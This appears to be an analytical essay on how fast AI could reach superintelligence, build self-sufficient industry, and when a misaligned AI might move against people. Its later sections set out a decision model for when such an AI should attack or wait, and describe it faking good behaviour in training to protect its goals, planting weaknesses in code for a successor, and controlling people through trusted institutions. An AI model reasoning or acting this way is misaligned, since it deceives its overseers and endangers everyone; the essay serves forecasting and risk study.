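In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how fast AI would improve after it takes over AI research. They measure this in years of progress at the recent pace, so they don't need to define superintelligence. They put the chance of more than three years' progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years' progress at about 20%. For the same amounts within four months, they give chances of about 40% and 10%.

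Davidson and Houlden start from an AI that can replace each human researcher with thirty equally capable copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. That gives a company 900 times as much research labour, but progress speeds up by less than that because the company has no more chips for experiments than before. Using surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, they estimate that software would at first improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They assume software efficiency had been doubling every three months, so at the median speed-up it would double in about eleven days.

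After this initial jump, the loop drives further progress. Their formula for the length of each doubling has the same form as the one above, with their main parameter, *r*, in place of M divided by β. They estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and a 60% chance that it exceeds 1, in which case progress accelerates. In their model, *r* falls to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible. They guess that this limit is between 6 and 16 tenfold gains away. This is one of their least certain numbers, and it has the largest effect on whether ten years of progress could fit into one.

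The 60% figure depends more on the initial jump than talk of an explosion suggests. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and chips for the other half, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. At eight times the old pace, a company makes eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of total progress, even without further acceleration. To make ten years of total progress in one year, software would have to improve at twenty times the old pace on average, which would usually require both a favourable *r* and a distant limit.

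OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to its reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think a gain as large as either of these, starting from AI that already matches top experts in AI research, would leave AI far beyond people in many fields. Such AI might still fall short of the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

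Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median case in *AI 2027*, which is close to the 17% of simulations in the newer AI Futures model that accelerate at least as sharply. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two groups measured speed differently, and Lifland says his team followed Davidson's earlier work in modelling diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check the AI's work or its safety, which makes their forecast faster, but they also hold the number of chips constant, which makes it slower. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

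### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

The strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. A company could have a million brilliant AI researchers waiting to use the same machines. Davidson discusses this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A sceptic would argue that once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can, progress slows, because new ideas keep getting harder to find and each needs more testing.

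Economists describe this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, like bakers and ovens. A bakery with one oven soon gains nothing from hiring more bakers.

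If labour and computing power are complements, research has a maximum speed, no matter how many AI researchers a company has or how clever they are. The table shows this maximum for a fixed number of chips, assuming labour and computing power carry equal weight in research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
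| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Economists have found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency rose tenfold. In the loop, M would fall towards zero as research approached its maximum speed, because better AI would add less and less research effort. At that speed, each doubling would take 2^β times as long as the last.

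Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power in AI companies themselves. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this time, so they could see how far companies had shifted from staff to computing power.

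Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate of the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is 2.58, which makes the two easy substitutes and an intelligence explosion plausible. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as an AI company's biggest models, which keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. An explosion would then require discoveries to get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

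The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that companies spend on research, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of what each company spent on training every year. This especially weakens the lower estimate. Because the assumed research computing power is a fixed share of training, it adds no information once the calculation controls for training. The result then depends on changes in the number of employees, many of whom may not do research at all. The higher estimate uses somewhat better data but does not account for the growing size of models.

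Davidson gives several reasons to expect the bottleneck to be weaker than in manufacturing. The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers by Lifland and Kokotajlo, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all of its researchers were as good as its best one. Given time, industries also reorganise to use whatever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might do this in weeks.

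Davidson's best reply is that the supply of experiments is not fixed, because if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability with the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Davidson points out that the world has been able to run a shrinking number of these over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. That is good evidence against the extreme view that only large experiments matter. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies also hired many more researchers over the decade, and their work may have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

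Davidson also finds the maximum speeds in the table implausibly low. He thinks trillions of superintelligent researchers would surely speed up algorithmic progress more than tenfold, even with today's chips, by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every piece of software. He bases this on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers. He concludes the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck makes little difference until AI supplies about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do, so it would probably affect the later part of an explosion more than the beginning.

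He put the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10–40%. An explosion here means a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) within a year without more hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that is five years of progress in one. His later forecasts with Houlden, 60% for three years of progress in one and 20% for ten, are compatible with this, but they assume an elasticity of exactly 1. He and Houlden lowered *r* to allow for scarce chips but set no maximum speed, so their figures, especially the one for ten years, are too high for anyone who takes the bottleneck more seriously than they do.

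Training time is the other obstacle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Davidson that Davidson's later work builds on, treats it as a delay that better algorithms can reduce. A company whose algorithms become eight times as efficient could train a better model in the usual three months, an equally good one in about eleven days, or something in between. Shortening the training run uses up part of the efficiency gain, which leaves less for improving the model. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model, their broad conclusions held.

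### Other routes to superintelligence

Superintelligence does not require M to exceed β. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, one of which is the software loop. It defines superintelligence as AI more capable than large organisations of people, and gives no date or probability for it.

The most predictable route to superintelligence is to keep adding computing power and data. Each year, hardware has been getting about 1.5 times better for its price, investment has grown about 2.5-fold, and algorithms have become at least three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years without any acceleration from AI research. In the invented example, the same gain took 40 months from software alone when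 M equalled β. So the transition could take a few years even if the feedback loop is weak, provided that investment keeps growing and more effective compute still makes AI more capable.

Superintelligence might also come from a new kind of AI that works better than today's large neural networks, but such a breakthrough is almost impossible to forecast. Another possibility is many human-level AIs working together, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single member could. It is unclear whether copies of the same model would gain much from working together, since human organisations benefit from their members knowing different things.

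In recursive improvement, the remaining route, Genewein and colleagues include more than AI writing better algorithms. AI can also produce data that trains its successors, as the game-playing system AlphaZero did by learning from its own games, and groups of AIs can divide up work and put the resources they save into growing further. These routes can operate at once and help one another. They can also meet seven kinds of friction:

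| Friction | What might reduce it |
|---|---|
| Too little good data | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Costs, energy use or demand for chips grow too fast | Profits from AI, and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks are not enough | Research into other designs, with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | AI that chooses better experiments |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning from direct experience, or large groups of AIs |
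| Nobody can reliably test superhuman ability | AI that helps create and check the tests |
| People deliberately slow development | Commercial pressure and international rivalry |

β measures how much harder research gets. The testing problem would lower M, because an AI cannot improve its choice of experiments if nobody can tell good results from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues think this problem is among the most plausible reasons for recursive improvement to stall. It gets less attention in the quantitative models, which assume that research taste keeps improving beyond the human range. Neither number clearly captures a shortage of data. The AI Futures model assumes that data improve at the same pace as algorithms, and Lifland moved his forecast for the Automated Coder later partly because data might not keep up.

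For most of these frictions, nobody knows whether they would delay superintelligence by months or by decades. Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for scaling laws of recursive improvement, regular patterns that would let researchers predict from its early stages where it will level off.

### What the measurements of 2026 reveal

Companies have begun to publish figures from those early stages. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

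A rise that steep suggests AI could soon be doing most of the research, which is where the loop begins. To estimate M, we would also need to know how much research effort increased between February and August, and how much software efficiency increased with it. AI's share of the work is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if supervision takes a lot of time.

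Direct estimates of the speed-up from AI vary widely. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their coding by 1.25 times and, seven months later, by 4 times. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2026 was 2 times. Better measurements may be hard to get because programmers no longer want to work without AI for a comparison. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty at METR in measuring the abilities of the models themselves.

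OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss have caused more alarm. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the data in November, hoping that companies would adopt a common measure for safety standards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the logarithm of perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI used, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

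A loop with M above β could produce such a bend, but so could several other things. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. In this account, OpenAI released the results of two years of ordinary human research at once, around March 2026, and then used computing power that had been waiting for a working method. If so, the bend is not evidence about M, because AI did not do the research, and using it to estimate β would be misleading, because the gains arrived long after the work. This explanation is unproven, but it fits the timing. Loss also depends on how much computing power went into each model, so we can't tell from the curve alone how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more chips.

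Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a bend that does not appear in two broad indices of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output.

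Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, and many people credit AI's help with the research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024). OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer, and Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later. If so, the pace of the leading models doubled only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, on three of its four measures. A one-time gain like this shortens the current doubling but does not make each later one shorter than the last.

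*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), provides better evidence about β. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than additional computing power to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates will have attributed to computing power some progress that came from better algorithms.

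This matters because β compares the research that goes in with the efficiency that comes out. If a company's research stock doubles every year and software efficiency triples, β is 0.63, but if efficiency rises sixfold, β is only 0.39. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates at both rates. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, β is probably lower than the public figures suggest, and a lower β favours acceleration. How much lower depends on how fast research has grown, which Kaplan does not say. The objection about chips also remains, because companies may need a great deal of computing power to discover algorithms that then save it. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

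Tests of research taste come closest to measuring M. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, reported by Halstead, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research choices whose quality the testers could check. Repeating such tests on each new model would show how fast taste improves as software improves. But the tests cover only choices with checkable answers, and it may take most of a year to learn whether a choice of research direction for that year was right.

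## How long before AI could do without people?

An AI with better research taste than any person would still depend on people to keep its computers running. It might design a superb robot factory, but people would have to build it. If a misaligned AI waits until it can survive without people before moving openly against them, the length of the interim period depends heavily on how fast it can build the infrastructure it needs to do so.

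### What a self-sufficient AI would need

Cotra counts AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves even if every human died. This test is demanding because AI systems depend on so many supplies. Data centres need electricity, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and maintenance. Chips wear out, so the AI systems would eventually need chip factories, along with the pure chemicals and highly complex machines those factories use. Robots would have to dig the mines, lay the cables and repair everything, including one another.

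With a large store of chips and enough robots to replace the broken ones, an AI might run for years without a chip factory, and it could use those years to build one. It could probably sustain itself with an industrial base much smaller than today's economy, though it is hard to say how much smaller.

The last few jobs that require people matter more for whether an AI could survive without them than for economic growth. Suppose people still had to do one task in twenty. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But that larger economy would still stop if those workers disappeared.

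To do without people, AI would need capable robots, which hardly exist yet, and researchers disagree about how soon they would follow human-level AI. Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects them to follow quickly. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines, so the hardware can already do skilled work when a competent person controls it. An AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to replace the operator.

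A less hopeful tradition starts from Moravec's paradox, that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as picking up a cup. In an illustrative calculation in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap of about 80 years comes from assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows by 22% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the recent growth of the computing power that runs AI at 2.5-fold a year, which would cut the gap to about 18 years. More efficient software would shorten it further. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that robots could trail far behind other AI if physical work turns out to need vastly more computing power.

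### *AI 2027* after superintelligence

The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings. In the race ending, a committee of company and government officials votes to keep using an AI that shows signs of misalignment. AI becomes superintelligent by December 2027 and kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Most of the two and a half years in between are spent on construction.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading AI, Agent-5, is advising powerful members of Congress, the cabinet and the military by December 2027. *AI 2027* says this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 might already be able to carry out a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and more physical force overall. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and gathers influence.

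In 2028 the US and China set up special economic zones for new factories, with AI as the central planner and little regulation. Each country's AI has convinced the military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. There are few robots at first, so Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct human workers in every detail of the construction. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

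The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces those of both countries. The old AIs were misaligned, and so is the new one. Most people live on a generous basic income or keep doing their old jobs for show, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and within months it decides that the people there are in the way.

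On AXRP in August 2026, the host asked Lifland why an AI so far ahead would take two years over this. Lifland said that the AI loses little by waiting, since it knows people are extremely unlikely to take back control, and that it wants to be very sure its industrial base can run without them. He conceded that it might be slightly odd for an AI to be certain of its hold over people but still unsure of its factories. He also said that he and his colleagues did not think much about the exact timing and do not feel strongly about the number of years. The gap in *AI 2027* should be read as one coherent guess about how long the construction would take, not as a forecast.

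### How doubling times turn into years

The robot economy in *AI 2027* is an example of an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once AI and robots build more factories and robots. Today a company that doubles its factories must also find twice as many workers. If factories can also make robots to do the work, their output can go straight back into expansion.

The time this takes is the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each. An automated sector that starts at 1% of today's industrial output has to double about 6.6 times to reach 100%. The length of a doubling is much harder to estimate.

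MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the one to three years it takes to build a power station or an advanced factory. If a group of automated factories can build an equal group in two years, and the owners use three-quarters of them to do so, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every 2.5 years. Reinvested income could speed this up. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock, covering the hours of five employees who each earn $50,000 a year, would pay for itself in under six months. If the owners spent all of that income on more robots, and someone could build them fast enough, the number of robots would double every six months or so.

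Binder instead uses the US government's records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if robots did all the work and every industry reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of what was produced, output would double every 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small part of total production that even a tenfold increase in their price would barely change the growth rate.

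Growth under human management has been slower. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that the number of industrial robots installed in China each year doubled about every 37 months between 2011 and 2023. At the other extreme, a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week, which shows that complex machinery can physically reproduce very fast. The table applies each of these rates to the same task.

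| Doubling time | Basis | Time to grow from 1% of today's industrial output to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 37 months | New industrial robots in China, 2011–2023 | About 20 years |
| 2.5 years | Automated factories in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example | About 17 years |
| 20 months | Binder's automated economy, with half of output reinvested | About 11 years |
| 1 year | The same economy, with everything reinvested | About 7 years |
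| 6 months | Robots that double as fast as they pay for themselves | A little over 3 years |
| 1 week | Fruit flies in ideal conditions | About 7 weeks |

The times in the table also depend on how large the automated sector is at the start and how large it needs to become. They halve if the sector starts at 10% of today's industry, or if the AI can survive with 10% of today's industry. If both are true, the sector is already large enough on the first day.

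None of these rates would apply at the beginning, when there are few robots and few machine tools to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, total economic output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He assumes human-level AI and no new technology, so growth should be faster with a superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, because people will have to help build the first capable robots. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the explosion into three phases: people working under AI direction, machines that reproduce themselves, and manufacturing with atomic precision. An AI could do without people only from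 the second phase onwards.

These figures also allow a rough check on *AI 2027*, whose million robots a month would be twelve million a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed in 2025 that the world made perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Reaching twelve million would take about ten doublings, or one every five weeks if it all happens in 2028, which is faster than any factory reproduces itself. But in the scenario, companies convert existing factories, as they did in the Second World War, and there are plenty to convert. A humanoid robot weighs about a tenth as much as a car, so twelve million of them would use about as much material as 1% of the cars the world makes each year. The obstacles are more likely to be specialised parts and the software that controls the robots.

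The zones then have about eighteen months, from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2030. They make about 30 million more robots if production doubles every year, or about 60 million if it doubles every six months. If each robot is as skilled as a person and works five times the hours, they could do the work of 150 to 300 million people. Industry employs roughly 900 million people, about a quarter of the world's workers, so the robots could replace between a sixth and a third of industrial workers. That might be enough for an AI that has only itself to supply. The timing in *AI 2027* is therefore arithmetically possible, but it requires the conversion to go well at the first attempt and robots to match skilled workers by 2029.

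### New technology and the pace of experiments

Doubling times of a few months or weeks would require much better robots and factories than anyone can build today. How soon those could be built depends on how fast AI could produce new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI would produce a century's worth within ten years of matching human researchers, unless people agree to slow down.

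They calculate that this would take a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. A tenfold increase would not be enough, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. To allow for laboratory equipment and slow experiments, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They conservatively project that AI's research effort would grow ten-millionfold over the decade, even if training runs stopped getting larger and AI did not speed up its own improvement. These estimates leave a large margin for error.

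Some of that room may be illusory, since thinking is only part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best possible experiment. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones in medicine. That is a fair reply about technology as a whole, but an AI could do without people only if every part of its supply chain worked, and faster progress in mathematics would not make up for a missing part.

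Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that the time experiments take puts a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, supports this with a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability *β*, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the most productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, then:

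Chance of a productive choice = *β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

If an AI has a *β* of 0.9, a human scientist has a *β* of 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive, the AI chooses a productive one 91% of the time and the scientist 19% of the time, so the AI makes progress 4.8 times as fast. The AI's advantage grows as productive hypotheses get rarer, but it can't exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of the two values of *β*.

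Each test also takes the same time no matter who chooses it. Luuk made tests in the simulated physical world take 100 times as long as tests in the digital one. Even an agent that always chose perfectly then took about 95 times as long to finish in the physical world as in the digital one. Compulsory approvals narrowed the gap between agents further. In the digital world, they cut the AI's advantage over the scientist from 8.6 times to 2.8, because both had to wait equally long for permission.

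The exact ceiling follows from Luuk's choice of numbers. Even an AI that chose perfectly would be only ten times as fast as a scientist whose *β* is 0.1. If the scientist's *β* were 0.01, the limit would be a hundred. The simulated agents also run one test at a time, while a real AI could run thousands at once and simulate others. A sounder conclusion is that some tests take a fixed time, and a plan that depends on several of them in a row takes at least as long as those tests combined. To find out whether a new motor lasts two years, an AI may have to run one for much of that time.

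This limit affects some of the doubling times in the table more than others. Binder's economy uses the production methods of 2017, so the one-year doubling needs hardly any discoveries beyond the AI and robots themselves. The faster rates depend on inventions, and the biological comparison depends on ones that nobody has begun to make. Luuk also exempts purely digital work, where tests can be very quick, and cases in which an AI already has the knowledge it needs. An AI might therefore gain influence over people, or break into their computers, long before it could run their factories.

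### Would the world adopt it that fast?

Even when a robot works, its maker has to find buyers and get permits, and the buyers have to fit it into an existing workplace. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, distinguishes obstacles that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of chips, from those that slow AI's effect on the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both kinds are serious, AI automates a little more of the economy, which helps make AI a little more capable, and this cycle takes decades to produce superintelligence.

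*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, concentrates on the second kind. In a presentation of the argument, Narayanan stresses the big gap between a model and a useful product. He and Kapoor think AI will affect the world only as fast as companies develop products and people adopt them, even if the invention of new AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. A companion guide from September 2025 therefore tells readers not to adopt the essay's view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, since a better model would not have refuted it.

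Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They found about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, because complex models are hard to check for every situation that might arise. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Regulation and the need to learn from experience add further delays. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman within hours by practising against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement had to be shown to be safe before the cars could drive in harder traffic and collect the data for the next one.

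*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may never have adopted a good sepsis predictor, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution arranging it. The share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project's *AI 2027* scenario also needs only three groups to adopt AI quickly: the AI companies, the government and the military. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently AI has learned so far, which need not be a permanent limit.

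The reply is convincing about advice and office work, where adopting AI means opening a web page, but much weaker about factories. The AI Futures Project itself accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit their plants, though it expects AI to help overcome them. But AI would need those industries to become self-sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger for the physical clock than for the other two. Politicians could come to rely on AI within a year or two, while power stations and mines could still need human crews for decades.

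Binder, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that competition between countries would weaken regulation. If most countries restricted automated factories and one allowed them, that country would soon have most of the world's industry, so they expect some country to allow them. Military rivalry has the same effect in *AI 2027*, where both governments waive their rules. Competition is a good reason to doubt that regulation would stop an industrial explosion permanently, but regulation could still delay one. Binder considers a few years of delay negligible, given that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. But once the interim period has begun, a delay of a few years may account for most of its length.

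### Control without self-sufficiency

An AI might not have to wait for any of this, because people can do the work that robots cannot. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of those they ruled. An AI could likewise get people to work for it by paying them well, threatening them, or controlling the governments and companies that already give them instructions.

In Joshua Clymer's scenario *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, as Lifland recalls it on AXRP, a misaligned AI attacks while it still needs people, then favours the countries that agree to work for it. Their labour keeps its computers running until its own industry is ready. Attacking early shortens the interim period by removing the longest step, but leaves the AI exposed. People who know they are working for an enemy can strike or sabotage the power supply, and the attack may have wrecked some of the factories and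 trade the AI needs. An AI that controls a peaceful economy through trusted institutions runs less risk of this, since most people wouldn't know there was anything to resist.

*AI 2027* is partly a story of this kind. In 2028 people build the factories, and the young robot economy depends heavily on supplies from the human one, according to a note to the scenario. Yet by then officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and nobody is in a position to stop it. If takeover means control that people cannot reverse, it has arguably happened by early 2028, before there are many robots. By that definition, the interim period in the scenario lasts about a year, starting with the automation of coding in early 2027, and the two years of factory building come after it.

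## Would a misaligned AI act early or wait?

How soon a misaligned AI moves against people depends on what it expects to gain by waiting. If it is about to lose its chance, it may act even though its odds are poor. If its odds are improving, it may behave well until it is almost certain to win. An early attempt that succeeds would end the interim period quickly, while a failed one would show everyone the danger and could add years to the period if governments respond by halting AI development.

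### Chances now and chances later

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth nothing. Its options then have these values:

Act now = chance of success now

Wait = *s* × chance of success later

Never try = *b*

Here *s* is the chance that the AI's goals survive until the later attempt, either in the same system or in its successor. The value of never trying, *b*, is what the AI can get while people stay in charge. A rational AI picks whichever of the three options has the highest value.

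In an invented example, an attempt has a 5% chance of success now and a 40% chance one generation of AI later.

| Chance that its goals survive | Acting now | Waiting | Best choice if *b* is 0 | Best choice if *b* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4% | Act now | Never try |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | Wait | Wait |

With *b* at 0, the AI should wait if its goals have more than a 12.5% chance of surviving. It then faces the same choice in the next generation. Suppose its chance of success is 40% in that generation and would be 70% in the one after. If its goals survive each change with probability 50%, it should act at 40%, even though it would probably fail, because waiting again would give those goals only a 35% chance of success. If the survival probability were 95%, waiting again would give them about a 67% chance, so the AI should wait. The AI in *AI 2027* can spend two years preparing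 because delay poses little risk to it.

The less secure an AI's goals are, the worse the odds of a successful takeover it should accept, and the more likely people are to see an attempt fail.

### How secure are its goals?

Training is the most immediate threat to an AI's goals. An AI that understands how its developers train it can give them the behaviour they want, whatever its real aims are. Training then doesn't specifically push those aims to change, but it doesn't preserve them either, and they may drift as a side effect. A superhuman AI might find a way to steer its own training. If the first AI with a realistic chance of taking over hasn't learned to do this, it would be in a hurry to act before its goals changed. It might also be much weaker than people usually imagine, still below human level at many tasks, and defences that would be useless against a superintelligence could stop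 it.

An AI might accept a small change in its goals in return for a large gain in ability. But small changes add up, and each new version would care a little less about the original aims. The company might also drop the model for reasons outside training, such as a rival's model being better or new managers wanting something else. The yearly risk from such events is probably lower than the risk from training, but the AI can do little about it, so it would still have some reason to act early even if training left its goals intact.

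A misaligned AI that waits also risks being replaced by a model with different goals. *Does scheming lead to adequate future empowerment?* (Carlsmith 2023) illustrates this with three hypothetical OpenAI models. GPT-6 cannot escape from OpenAI's control, but GPT-8, two years later, can. GPT-6 may protect its own goals by behaving well in training, but this does not give GPT-8 the same goals. To pass them on, GPT-6 would have to know how to shape GPT-7's goals, get an opportunity to do so, and use it while people are monitoring its work. GPT-7 would then have to do the same for GPT-8. If each handover had a 50% chance of success, GPT-6's goals would reach GPT-8 with a probability of 25%.

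Successive AIs could also end up with the same goals without any effort on their part, if similar training methods tend to produce similar goals. GPT-6 would then have a reason to help GPT-8 escape, for instance by leaving weaknesses in the code that GPT-8 will run on. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes whether goals will match in this way as hard to predict. They cannot match if what the AI cares about is itself, and companies could make a match less likely by changing the training data between generations. A successor might also reward the earlier AI for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms beforehand. The earlier AI could try to shape its successor's goals deliberately, but it would have to do so in secret, and the company's own researchers will have just failed to give an AI the goals they intended.

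These are good reasons to think that *s* is low for early systems, but they get weaker as AI takes over AI research. An AI that runs the whole training process has far more opportunity to choose its successor's goals than one that grades some of the training exercises, and Redwood Research expects a misaligned AI's prospects to improve drastically at that point. If a software intelligence explosion follows, the next generation may also be only weeks away, so the case for waiting would be strongest when people have the least time to notice a problem.

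### When is an attempt worth making at all?

Failure can be worse than nothing, and success is worth more to some AIs than to others. Let *q* be the chance of success, and *W* the value to the AI of the world it would control, minus whatever it dislikes about the way it would get there. *F* is the value of failing, and *B* the value of the best option without a takeover. An attempt is worthwhile if:

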